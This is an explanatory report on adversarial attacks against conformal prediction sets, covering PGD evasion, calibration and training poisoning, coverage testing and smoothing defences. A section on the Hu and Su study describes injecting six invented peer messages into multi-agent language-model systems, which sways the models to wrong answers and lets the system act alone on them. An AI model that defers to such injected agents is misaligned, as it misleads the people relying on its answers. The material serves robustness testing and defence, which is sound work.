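# Attacks on conformal prediction sets: coverage, set size and subgroups

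## Conformal prediction and what an attacker can change

Conformal prediction is a method for attaching a stated error rate to the output of a trained model. Instead of a classifier's single best guess, it gives a set of labels that contains the true label with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. A clear photograph of a squirrel may get one label, and a blurred one may get five. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method in the 1990s. Interest has grown sharply over about the last ten years, largely because the method assumes very little about the data and works with any model, including neural networks that nobody knows how to analyse directly.

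The 90% guarantee assumes that new inputs behave like the labelled examples used to tune the system. An attacker who alters the inputs can break this assumption, and the guarantee then no longer holds. An attacker can also spoil the sets while overall coverage stays at 90%. The sets can grow too large to use, shrink in the cases where the user needed a warning, or fail for one group of people while average coverage stays on target. Which of these an attack can cause depends on how the sets are built.

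### From scores to sets

The most commonly used version is split conformal prediction, which divides the data into one part that trains the model and another, the calibration set, that the model never sees in training. The calibration set determines how large the prediction sets must be. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. The procedure has four steps.

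1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly label y fits input x according to the trained model. Higher means worse.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration examples. This gives n numbers s₁, …, sₙ.
3. Sort them and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. Here α is the permitted rate of missing the true label, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the rank comes out larger than n, set q to infinity.
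4. For a new input x, compute the score of every possible label and keep those with s(x, y) ≤ q. These labels are the prediction set C(x).

For example, let a label's score be 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose the nine calibration scores are .05, .10, .12, .20, .25, .30, .35, .45 and .60, and α = 0.1. Then (n+1)(1−α) = 10 × 0.9 = 9, so q is the ninth smallest score, .60. A label enters the set if 1 − p ≤ .60, or p ≥ .40.

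If a new input has three possible labels with probabilities of .70, .20 and .10, its set contains one label, because only the first reaches the threshold of .40. Probabilities of .48, .42 and .10 give a set with two labels. Probabilities of .38, .35 and .27 give an empty set, because no label reaches .40. Some implementations avoid empty sets by always including the top label. With this threshold, no set can hold more than two labels, however many classes there are, because three probabilities of at least .40 would add up to more than one.

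The "+1" in the rank matters when n is small. With the same nine scores and α = 0.05, the rank is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there is no tenth score. Nine examples are too few to guarantee 95% coverage with a finite q, so q is infinite and every label enters every set.

### Where exchangeability enters

The coverage theorem for these sets is short. If the n calibration examples and the new example (Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁) are exchangeable, then

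P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) ) ≥ 1 − α.

Examples are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove the theorem in several ways in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. If no scores are tied, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so the sets are not overly cautious.

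In the proof that Angelopoulos and Bates give, an attacker can break the step that assumes the examples are exchangeable. The steps before it follow from definitions. The true label is in the set exactly when its score is at most q, and q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. So coverage equals the probability that the new example's score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. If the examples are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the n+1 positions among the sorted calibration scores. The chance that it lands in one of the lowest k is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α. In the toy case, this chance is 9/10.

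By this argument, a terrible model gets the same coverage as a good one. The argument holds only if nobody has pushed the new example's score up or down after the threshold was set.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes the prediction set as all labels for which a statistical test at level α fails to reject exchangeability. In split conformal prediction, the test counts the calibration scores at least as large as the candidate label's score, adds one, and divides by n+1. The label stays in the set if the result exceeds α. To remove the true label, an attacker therefore has to make its score unusually high compared with the calibration scores. In the toy case, a true label with score .58 has one calibration score above it, so the result is 2/10 and the label stays. If the attacker raises the score to .62, the result falls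 to 1/10, which does not exceed 0.1, and the label is removed.

The probability in the theorem is an average over both new inputs and random draws of the calibration set. A particular system, calibrated once, may have coverage above or below 1−α. With distinct scores, that coverage follows a Beta(n+1−l, l) distribution, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For nine calibration examples and α = 0.1, the average is 90%, but about one system in ten would cover less than 77%. With 1,000 examples, Angelopoulos and Bates report that coverage is usually between 88% and 92%. Anyone testing for an attack needs to know this range first, because a measured coverage of 88.5% could come from an unlucky draw of the calibration set.

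### Validity, efficiency and three scores

Validity means coverage of at least 1−α, and efficiency means small sets on average. The theorem guarantees validity for any score, but it doesn't limit set size. If the scores were pure noise, a ten-class system at α = 0.1 would still be valid, but it would include each label with a probability of about 90%. The average set would then contain about nine of the ten labels, too many to be useful.

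Efficiency depends entirely on the score, which in turn depends on the model. Tibshirani and colleagues show that, of all methods valid for exchangeable data, the most efficient ranks labels by their true conditional probability given the input. That probability is unknown, so practitioners use the model's estimate of it. An attacker who distorts the estimates can therefore directly change set size. Three scores recur in the research on attacks.

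**HPS**, the high-probability score, which some papers call THR, is the score from the toy case, s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x), where p is the model's probability. It depends only on the probability of the label being scored. If the model's probabilities are right, it gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard inputs too rarely and easy ones more often than necessary.

**Adaptive prediction sets (APS)** address that unevenness. A label's score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the labels ranked above it. For probabilities .50, .30 and .20, the scores are .50, .80 and 1.00. A common variant counts only a random fraction of the label's own probability, which breaks ties and gives exact coverage. The true label's score rises when the labels ranked above it gain probability, so an attacker has to consider the whole ranking.

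**RAPS** (regularised adaptive prediction sets) adds a penalty to the APS score for labels far down the ranking: s_RAPS(x, y) = s_APS(x, y) + λ · max(0, rank(y) − k₀). The user chooses the penalty strength λ and the rank k₀ after which the penalty starts. When there are many classes, APS sets can include many improbable labels, and the penalty reduces their number.

Papers differ on whether a higher score means a better or worse fit, which makes their formulas easy to confuse. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024), for example, uses scores where higher means a better fit and keeps labels that score above a threshold. An attack that raises that threshold corresponds to one that lowers q in this report.

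### How small changes to an input move the scores

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that produces a large change in a model's output. In the standard demonstration, someone adds a faint pattern to a photograph, too weak for a person to notice, and the classifier names a different object with high confidence. The pattern looks like noise but is computed to change the classifier's answer.

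Researchers define a "small" change δ by choosing a norm and a budget ε. Under the L∞ norm, the attacker may alter every pixel value by up to ε. Under the L2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The same ε therefore allows different changes under the two norms. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each may move by 8/255, about 0.031, the L2 length of the change can reach 1.74. A claim of robustness "at ε = 0.1" is meaningless without the norm and the scale of the inputs. For binary data, such as which words occur in a document, Zargarbashi and colleagues count flipped bits instead, with separate limits for bits added and bits deleted.

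To find a damaging change inside the budget, most attackers use gradients. During training, an algorithm computes how the model's loss (a measure of its error) would respond to a slight change in each of the model's weights, and then moves the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker runs the same calculation with the roles reversed: hold the weights fixed, compute how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel, and move the pixels so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step of size ε. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

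xₜ₊₁ = Proj[ xₜ + η · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ) ]

Here f is the model, L the loss, y the true label and η the step size. Many papers write α for the step size, which is unrelated to the α of conformal prediction. "Proj" means that after each step the attacker brings the image back inside the budget. Under L∞, any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε is clipped to the limit. To compute each step, the attacker needs the gradients of the model or of a substitute similar enough that its gradients point in useful directions.

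PGD lets the attacker choose L. An ordinary attack uses the classification loss to produce a wrong answer, but a wrong answer does not necessarily remove the true label from the prediction set. In the toy case, if the true label ends up at .42 behind a wrong label at .48, the classifier is wrong but the set still contains the true label. To attack coverage, the attacker has to push the true label's score past q. This can happen without changing the classifier's answer. Suppose the true label starts at .45, ahead of .30 and .25, and a perturbation moves the three to .38, .33 and .29. The classifier is still right, but the set is now empty.

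Set size is harder to use as an attack objective. Because it is a count, it stays constant as the pixels change and jumps only when a label crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero between jumps. An attack on set size, such as OPSA, therefore needs a smooth substitute for the count.

### What the attacker can reach and what for

An attacker can change the test inputs, the calibration data or the model's training data. Changing test inputs once the system is running is called evasion, and tampering with either of the other two is called poisoning.

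Calibration data are an attractive target because they affect the prediction sets only through a single number, q. In the example with nine scores, suppose the attacker alters the example with score .60 so that it scores .05. The ninth smallest score becomes .45, and a label now needs a probability of at least .55 to enter the set, so sets shrink and true labels drop out. If the attacker instead takes the example with score .05 and swaps its label for one to which the model gives a probability of 5%, its score and q both become .95, and any label with a probability of at least 5% enters the set. One altered example in nine is a large share. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, and each altered example moves it by at most one rank. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore limit the number of calibration examples this kind of attacker may change, and treat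 altered features and altered labels separately.

As for aims, there are four that matter here.

- A coverage attack removes the true label from the set.
- An enlarging attack adds labels, so that the system expresses doubt it should not have.
- A shrinking attack removes labels, so that the system expresses confidence it should not have.
- An attack on a subgroup concentrates the damage on some people and spares the rest.

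An attack aimed at a subgroup is the easiest kind to overlook. Angelopoulos and Bates show why with an example that doesn't involve an attacker. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%, and the prediction sets always contain the true label for people in A and never for people in B. Coverage over the whole population is then exactly the 90% target.

The aims of enlarging and shrinking also appear in earlier work outside conformal prediction. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) set out a threat model in which the attacker wants to corrupt a model's estimate of its own uncertainty, regardless of whether its prediction is right. They class overconfidence attacks, which lower the uncertainty estimate, as a threat to the system's integrity. They class underconfidence attacks, which raise it, as a threat to availability,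 since people stop using outputs that always look unreliable. Formally, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that minimizes γ · U(x + δ), where U is the uncertainty estimate, γ = 1 for overconfidence and γ = −1 for underconfidence. Their own attacks were overconfidence attacks on measures such as the variance of a model's predictions. The formula also works with set size as U, in which case an overconfidence attack shrinks the prediction set and an underconfidence attack enlarges it.

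An attacker may want to raise or lower a model's uncertainty estimate. Ledda and colleagues (2023) describe a doctor who uses the estimate to decide which tumour scans need a closer look. An attacker who raises the uncertainty on every scan makes the doctor spend hours on cases that needed minutes. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a whole hospital, where inflated uncertainty about patients' data triggers unnecessary tests. The 2023 paper's example of overconfidence is a crowd-counting tool that police use to monitor gatherings. The tool undercounts in bad light, and high uncertainty would warn officers to ignore the count. If an attacker suppresses the uncertainty, the officers trust a figure that understates the danger.

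A doctor who relies on prediction sets is exposed to both kinds of attack. Suppose she sensibly signs off single-label sets quickly and spends more time on longer ones. A shrinking attack turns {benign, malignant} into {benign}, so she signs it off quickly. An enlarging attack gives every patient a set of six diagnoses. Each set still contains the true diagnosis, so coverage holds, but her judgement may suffer. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites evidence that people are more accurate at a task when they get smaller sets.

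A small prediction set is weak evidence that an input is clean. Tampering may make the model more uncertain and so produce a larger set, and researchers once proposed using high uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, one such detector caught 96% of adversarial examples with 1% false alarms, as Ledda and colleagues recount. A later attack that lowered the uncertainty and changed the prediction at the same time evaded the detector 98% of the time, although it needed notably large perturbations.

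Attackers can also be selective. Ledda and colleagues review an attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that lowers the model's confidence where it is right and raises it where it is wrong, leaving every predicted label unchanged so that the user notices nothing. The attacker must know which predictions are wrong, and a coverage attack likewise needs the true label or a good guess at it. Shrinking or enlarging sets indiscriminately requires neither. Testers can use the 2024 paper's idea of measuring the whole range of uncertainty that an attacker can reach for a given input and budget. In conformal prediction, that range runs from the smallest to the largest set reachable from that input.

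### Three cases in which the theorem holds or fails

An attack's effect on coverage depends on whether the new example's score is still equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. The table shows three cases.

| Calibration data | Test inputs | Model | Exchangeability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | attacked | clean | fails | Coverage can fall below 1−α. A check on clean held-out data will miss it; a check on attacked inputs with known labels will find it. |
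| attacked | attacked in the same way | clean | holds | Coverage stays at 1−α or above. The sets grow. |
| clean | clean | poisoned | holds | Coverage stays at 1−α or above, so coverage checks show nothing. Set size and subgroup coverage may both get worse. |

As a crude example with the nine scores, suppose an attack adds .15 to the true label's score on every test input but leaves the calibration data alone. Then q stays at .60, and a true label stays in the set only if its clean score was .45 or less. That holds for eight of the ten positions, so coverage drops from about 90% to about 80%. If the attack adds .30, the cut-off is .30 and coverage is about 60%. Cresswell describes two possible effects of perturbed inputs: the sets may miss the true label, or they may keep it and become far larger. The theorem protects against neither, because its exchangeability assumption no longer holds.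 Poisoning the calibration data and leaving the test inputs clean would also break exchangeability.

If the same attack also alters the calibration examples, each calibration score rises by .15, q becomes .75, and coverage returns to 90%. But a label then needs a probability of only .25 to enter the set, so a set can hold up to four labels instead of two. The calibration examples could be altered this way if somebody tampered with a scanner before the hospital collected its calibration images, or if the defender deliberately calibrated on simulated attacks. Coverage survives because applying the same operation to every member of an exchangeable sequence leaves the sequence exchangeable. Zargarbashi and colleagues rely on this when they apply randomized smoothing, which averages scores over random noise, to both calibration and test inputs.

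But it is hard to ensure that calibration and test examples are perturbed in the same way. An attacker who knows the finished threshold q can tailor each test perturbation to push a score just past it. Nobody could have done that to the calibration examples, because q had not yet been computed. A defender who calibrates against one version of PGD has coverage against that version, but no theorem guarantees coverage if the attacker switches to a better one.

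The theorem is most easily mistaken for a defence when the model has been poisoned. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the guarantee holds regardless of the model's accuracy, so an attacker who only spoils the training data cannot break it. But the attacker can still enlarge the prediction sets. Suppose the poisoned model spreads its probability so thinly that q is .85. Labels then need a probability of only .15 to enter a set, so a set can hold six of them, while measured coverage is still 90%. An attacker with finer control could spoil the model only for particular inputs, as in the poisoning attack by Li and colleagues, or only for one group of people.

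For split conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues require the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable given the training data. Training data that are independent of both satisfy this, however corrupt they are. An attacker who has seen the calibration set could break that independence by poisoning the training data so that the model does unusually well on the calibration examples. Their scores would then be low, q would be too small for new inputs, and coverage on those inputs would fall, even though every calibration example and test input was genuine.

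## Testing whether perturbed inputs break coverage

A coverage test measures how often a system's prediction sets still contain the true label when an attacker perturbs the inputs. The calibration data stay clean because this attacker acts after the defender has fixed the threshold. For split conformal prediction, the test has five steps.

1. Compute q from clean calibration examples and leave it unchanged from then on.
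2. Measure coverage on clean test inputs. It should be close to 1−α. If it isn't, something was wrong before the attack.
3. For each test input, search within the budget ε for the change that raises the true label's score the most.
4. Build the sets for the perturbed inputs with the original q, and count how many contain the true label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a range of budgets, and the whole procedure for several random splits into calibration and test data.

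The result is a curve of coverage against ε. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious network traffic, gives the formula for this curve. Let F_adv(s) be the share of attacked inputs whose true label scores at most s. Coverage under attack is F_adv(q), while the same share on clean inputs is about 1−α. An attack that raises scores lowers F_adv(q), and nothing in the method limits this drop. If the attack drives the true label's probability close to zero on every input, coverage falls to zero.

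Coverage at large ε is a useful check on the attack. With an unlimited budget, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so coverage should approach zero as ε grows. If it levels off at 60%, the most likely explanation is that the search in step 3 is failing.

### A wrong answer and a missing label

Most published attacks aim to change the classifier's top prediction, and testers often reuse them to measure coverage. This mostly works with the HPS score, which is 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the true label. The usual classification loss is −log p, so any step that raises the loss also raises the score. PGD run for its full number of steps on that loss is therefore a coverage attack. But some attacks stop as soon as the classifier is wrong, when the set may still contain the true label. A coverage attack has to continue until that label's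 score passes the threshold q.

With APS, the loss and the score can move in opposite directions. A label's APS score equals one minus the total probability of the labels ranked below it. Suppose the true label has probability .25 and the other two have .60 and .15, so its score is .85. A perturbation that changes the three to .21, .60 and .19 raises the loss, because the true label has lost probability, but lowers its APS score to .81, so a lower threshold would now include it in the set. An attack used to test an APS system should therefore target the APS score directly.

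In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) provided the demonstration that later work builds on and proposed the first conformal method designed to withstand such attacks. They tested ordinary ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They split the held-out images into equal calibration and test halves, attacked only the test half with PGD under the L2 norm, and repeated this for 50 random splits. On clean images, the sets reached the 90% coverage target. The table gives their results with the HPS score.

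| Dataset | L2 budget | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 89.94% | 26.70% | 27.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 71.03% | 12.19% | 29.24% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 75.69% | 19.59% | 38.02% |

These budgets are tiny. A perturbation with an L2 length of 0.125, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, changes each value by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly half a brightness step in an ordinary image file.

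Under attack, coverage on CIFAR-10 is almost the same as accuracy. The clean classifier is right about 90% of the time, so sets with 90% coverage need little more than the top label, and a true label that is no longer ranked first usually drops out. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, sets need more labels to reach 90% coverage. Coverage under attack exceeds accuracy by 17 points on CIFAR-100 and 18 on ImageNet, so on at least that share of images the set contained the true label even though the classifier was wrong.

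Coverage under attack can also be lower than accuracy. For a different network, VGG-19, on CIFAR-10, Gendler and colleagues report coverage of about 30% under attack, while their accuracy table lists 55% for the attacked VGG network. If both figures describe the same attack, as they appear to, then on about a quarter of the images the classifier was right but the set missed the true label. This can happen because the network's clean accuracy of 93% is above the 90% coverage target, so the threshold can be strict enough to exclude a correct answer given with reduced confidence. A tester who recorded only accuracy would have badly underestimated the loss of coverage.

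### Attacking a score averaged over noise

Some systems add random noise to each input and average the score over many noisy copies. Plain PGD is a poor test of such a system because it computes the gradient at the clean image, where the system never evaluates the model. On a CIFAR image, noise of scale σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 28, more than a hundred times a perturbation budget of 0.25. The gradient at the clean image may therefore be a poor guide to the model's behavior on the noisy copies.

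The attack designed for this case is a variant of PGD that Salman and colleagues published in 2019. Gendler and colleagues call it SmoothAdv, and others call it PGDSmooth. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of noise vectors, adds each to the current perturbed image, and averages the model's probability for the true label over the batch. The gradient of the loss on that average gives a direction that lowers this probability for most of the noisy copies at once. The perturbation is the same in every copy but the noise differs, so averaging preserves the effect of the perturbation and tends to cancel the effect of the noise.

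Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, used both attacks on CIFAR-10. They calibrated on clean images and measured coverage under attack at several L2 budgets. They attacked ordinary conformal prediction with PGD and the noise-based versions with PGDSmooth, because PGDSmooth hurts smoothed scores more than PGD does. Ordinary coverage dropped sharply even when the perturbations were too small for a person to notice. Coverage fell more slowly when the system added noise to its inputs, even with a single noisy copy of each input and no adjustment to the threshold. Their single-copy method, RCP1, uses this resistance to provide a coverage guarantee.

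Gendler and colleagues found similar resistance when they averaged scores over many copies. With the threshold again unadjusted, SmoothAdv lowered coverage to 86.78% on CIFAR-10, 87.10% on CIFAR-100 and 88.12% on ImageNet. These models were trained on noisy images, so both the training and the averaging contributed to the improvement over coverage of 27% to 38%.

The noise must be fresh for each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds on average over noise draws, and that an adversary can break coverage if the noise is fixed. A tester who saves one noise vector and lets the attack optimise against it is therefore testing a system the guarantee doesn't cover. If the deployed software reuses a random seed, however, that is the right test.

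### Telling an attack from chance

A loss of sixty points needs no statistics, but a drop of two or three points has to be compared with the normal spread between calibration sets. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the Beta distribution introduced earlier becomes Beta(901, 100). Its mean is 901/1001, or 90.0%, and its standard deviation is

√( 901 × 100 / (1001² × 1002) ) ≈ 0.0095.

Two standard deviations on either side of the mean give the range of 88% to 92% mentioned earlier.

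A tester can only estimate the true coverage from the share of covered inputs in a finite test set, which adds more variation. With m test inputs, the variance is multiplied by (1001 + m)/m. The standard deviation is 1.0 percentage point for 10,000 test inputs and 1.3 for 1,000. A measured coverage of 88% on 1,000 inputs is only 1.5 standard deviations below target, so it is weak evidence that coverage is broken. A result of 85% is 3.7 below, which would very rarely happen by chance.

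Published results fit the formula well. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zargarbashi and colleagues, each run used about 205 calibration images and 1,843 test images, with a target of about 92%. Coverage on clean images had a standard deviation of 2.0 points over 100 runs, which matches the formula. The small losses that Gendler and colleagues measured with smoothed scores are too large to be explained by random variation between splits. With 5,000 calibration and 5,000 test images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.6 points for a single split, and coverage of 86.78% is more than five standard deviations below 90%.

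It is better still to compare each test input with itself. Keep q fixed, build the set for the clean input and again for the attacked one, and count the changes. The luck of the calibration draw affects both measurements equally and drops out of the difference. Hu and Su, whose study of language models follows, prove that the loss of coverage equals

P( clean score ≤ q < attacked score ) − P( attacked score ≤ q < clean score ),

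the share of inputs that the attack pushes out of coverage minus the share that it brings in. Suppose a lucky calibration gives 92.0% coverage on 1,000 clean inputs, and the attack removes 40 true labels and restores 5. Coverage is now 88.5%, which on its own looks like chance. But the loss of 3.5 points has a standard error of only 0.7, so the attack clearly caused it.

### Peer pressure on a language model

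An attacker can break a language model's coverage without changing the question. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied systems in which language-model agents read one another's answers before giving their own. The defender calibrates on answers that agents give alone. The attacker controls one of the agents, or the software that passes messages between them, and inserts six short lines, such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)," in which invented peers all give the same wrong answer. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, internal scores or the calibration data.

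Hu and Su use the HPS score, which they call LAC. They illustrate the attack with a prediction set that includes every answer with a probability of at least .42. On its own, the model gives the correct option a probability of .55, so the set includes it. After the model reads its peers' output, the correct option falls to .25 and a wrong one rises to .70, so the set contains only the wrong one.

The main experiment used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. With one threshold for all four models, coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. In the first of three runs, the peers pushed 19.8% of the items out of coverage and brought 3.2% in. When the peers disagreed among themselves or all gave the right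 answer, coverage rose to about 94%. Giving one of the peers a title such as "lab supervisor" made almost no difference.

A wider experiment added two smaller Qwen models and five more types of task, and coverage under unanimous wrong answers fell to 69.8%. The loss was largest on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, where coverage fell from 87.7% to 62.3%. In the main experiment, a higher coverage target reduced the loss. Coverage fell to 86.4% with a 95% target, while a 99% target was still met, but at 99% the threshold is so loose that the prediction sets exclude almost nothing.

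Recalibration only partly helped. The four models shared a threshold that admitted any answer with a probability above about 0.0004. It was this low because three of the models often gave the right answer almost no probability, even when alone. Llama rarely did, so it seemed immune under the shared threshold, with 99.3% coverage. When Hu and Su gave each model its own threshold, coverage fell to 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 61% for Qwen, and stayed at 90% only for Gemma. With a 95% target, separate thresholds did better, but coverage was still about 90% for Qwen and about 88% for Mistral.

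Reweighting the calibration examples, a standard correction for a change in the mix of inputs, had no effect. Each weight is the ratio of a question's frequency in the test data to its frequency in the calibration data. The questions were the same in both, so every weight was one.

Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored coverage to 90.0% but made the sets larger. It also requires the defender to anticipate the pressure. Hu and Su point out that a defender who could tell which items the attacker had tampered with could discard them.

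A model's confidence when answering alone did not predict how much its probability for the correct answer would fall under pressure. Qwen-7B and Gemma both started with an average probability of about .76, but Qwen-7B's fell by .75 and Gemma's by .15. How often a model switched its answer when its peers disagreed was a better predictor, although this ranking is tentative because each comparison included only six models.

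The attacker can also choose which questions to attack. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities into one predictor. Among the 10% of questions just above the threshold, where the predictor was unsure but its sets usually still contained the right answer, coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4% when every question came with wrong peers. Attacking only the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence cut coverage on those questions from 92.2% to 51.9%, and overall coverage from 90.1% to 86.0%. Attacking a random 10% lowered coverage on the chosen questions by only 14 points.

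Overall coverage of 86% would be hard to recognise as the result of an attack, because clean coverage varied between splits with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The run contained 300 questions, half of them used for calibration. The small sample also weakens the evidence on the band, which contains about 30 questions. Coverage within the band varied by some 20 points between splits, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

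Hu and Su stress that an attacker can choose the targets without knowing the correct answers. But the invented peers in their experiments always named an answer known to be wrong. An attacker who picked one of four options at random would sometimes push the model towards the right one, so the attack would do less damage.

The loss of coverage matters most when software acts on the sets. Hu and Su tested a rule from earlier work that lets the system act alone when the set contains one answer and otherwise calls in a person. Of the questions on which peer pressure changed the averaged predictor's answer from right to wrong, 12.1% produced a set containing only the wrong answer, so the system acted on it alone. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they report on, the share was 71.4%.

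A norm budget cannot describe this attack. If x is the question, the attacker does not change x, so a certificate covering every perturbation with an L2 length of up to 0.25 does not apply to six added sentences from invented colleagues. The tester can still calibrate on clean data, keep q fixed, run the attack, and count how often the prediction sets contain the correct answer, but has to define the attacker's power in other terms, such as how many messages the attacker can insert and through which channels. Hu and Su always used six peers and did not test how coverage depends on the number. They also left a complete attack on a deployed multi-agent system for later work. Their results show that the mechanism exists, but because their models date from 2024, the results do not show how strongly it affects the most capable systems of 2026.

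### Results that mislead

Testing with a weak attack can overstate robustness, because the measured coverage is only an upper limit on coverage under the worst attack within the same budget. Gendler and colleagues acknowledge that a more effective attack could lower their measured values. A small budget can also make a system look more robust than it is. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, object that work on conformal prediction had used an L2 budget of 0.125 on CIFAR images, when research on adversarial defences commonly uses 0.5. Using too few steps also weakens an attack. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, chose the one-step fast gradient sign method because it takes little enough computation to run at many budgets. This method suits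 a comparison between budgets, but coverage may be lower under an attack with a hundred steps.

A lower limit on coverage requires a proof. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) derives one for ordinary conformal prediction that holds for all budgets at once. The worst possible coverage lies between such a limit and the lowest coverage any attack has reached. If the two are far apart, the tester can't yet say how robust the system is.

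Attacks that don't account for the defence give similarly misleading results. Plain PGD against a smoothed score is the clearest case, but the same problem can occur whenever the attacker's gradient leaves out a step between the input and the score. The attack should optimise the score that the deployed system compares with q, including any noise, resizing or other processing.

Coverage can also hold because the sets include every option. When Hu and Su replaced HPS with APS, coverage in the vulnerable band barely changed. But the APS sets contained an average of 4.0 of the 4 options, so they almost always included the correct answer, even under attack. Coverage should therefore be reported with the average set size.

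The easiest mistake is to perturb the calibration data. This happens if a script attacks the whole held-out set before splitting it, or if a cache returns attacked images under their original names. Calibration and test scores then rise together, and coverage looks intact. Qian and Xing show that coverage under a given test attack rises steadily with the strength of the attack on the calibration data, so even a weak attack on that data hides part of the loss in coverage. Liu and colleagues found good coverage under a 100-step PGD attack on undefended models, with sets that held nearly every class. Attacked calibration data would produce this pattern, so anyone comparing that result with the 27% coverage that Gendler and colleagues found should first check how each group calibrated.

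Step 2 of the test catches this error because a threshold computed from attacked examples is too loose for clean inputs, which raises clean coverage above the target. With 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 clean test inputs, 95% coverage is 3.7 standard deviations above a 90% target, and the tester should inspect the calibration data before running any attack.

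## Restoring coverage under attack

A defender can restore the coverage guarantee by working out how much an attack could raise a label's score and raising the threshold by that amount. If no perturbation within the budget ε can raise any label's score by more than M, the defender calibrates on clean data as usual to get the threshold q, then keeps every label with a score of at most q + M.

1. The clean test example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, so its true label scores at most q with probability at least 1−α.
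2. Whenever the clean score is at most q, the attacked score is at most q + M.
3. The set built from the attacked input therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1−α.

The defender never sees the clean input but doesn't need to, because step 1 only concerns the score that input would have had. The argument holds only for attacks that stay within ε, but it covers all of them, including future algorithms and attacks by someone who knows q.

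A small M is hard to find because a tiny perturbation can move an ordinary classifier's HPS score for the true label from near 0 to near 1. If M is close to 1, every label enters every set, and the guarantee holds but is useless. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain a smaller M and how much computation that takes.

### Smoothing the score

The first such method was RSCP, short for randomly smoothed conformal prediction, which Gendler and colleagues proposed alongside their attack experiments. It starts from any score s between 0 and 1, averages it over many noisy copies of the input, and transforms the average:

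S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( E[ s(x + v, y) ] ), where v is Gaussian noise of scale σ.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹ converts an average score of .50 to 0, .84 to about 1, and .98 to about 2.

Averaging limits the attacker because the noisy copies of the clean image and those of the attacked image overlap heavily. An attack of length ε moves the whole cloud of copies by ε. The average rises most for a score function that equals 1 where the moved cloud is dense enough relative to the original and 0 everywhere else. With Gaussian noise, the boundary between the two regions is a plane perpendicular to the move. For such a function, an average of Φ(z) rises to Φ(z + ε/σ), and no other function with the same starting average gives a larger rise. The transformed score S̃ therefore rises by at most ε/σ, so it is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ.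 This gives M = ε/σ and a corrected threshold of q + ε/σ on the transformed scale.

If the nine calibration scores from the toy example are averages over noise, with ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the threshold of .60 becomes .25 on the transformed scale. Adding ε/σ = 0.5 gives .75, which corresponds to an average score of .77. A label now needs an average probability of .23 to enter the set, down from .40, so a set can hold up to four labels instead of two.

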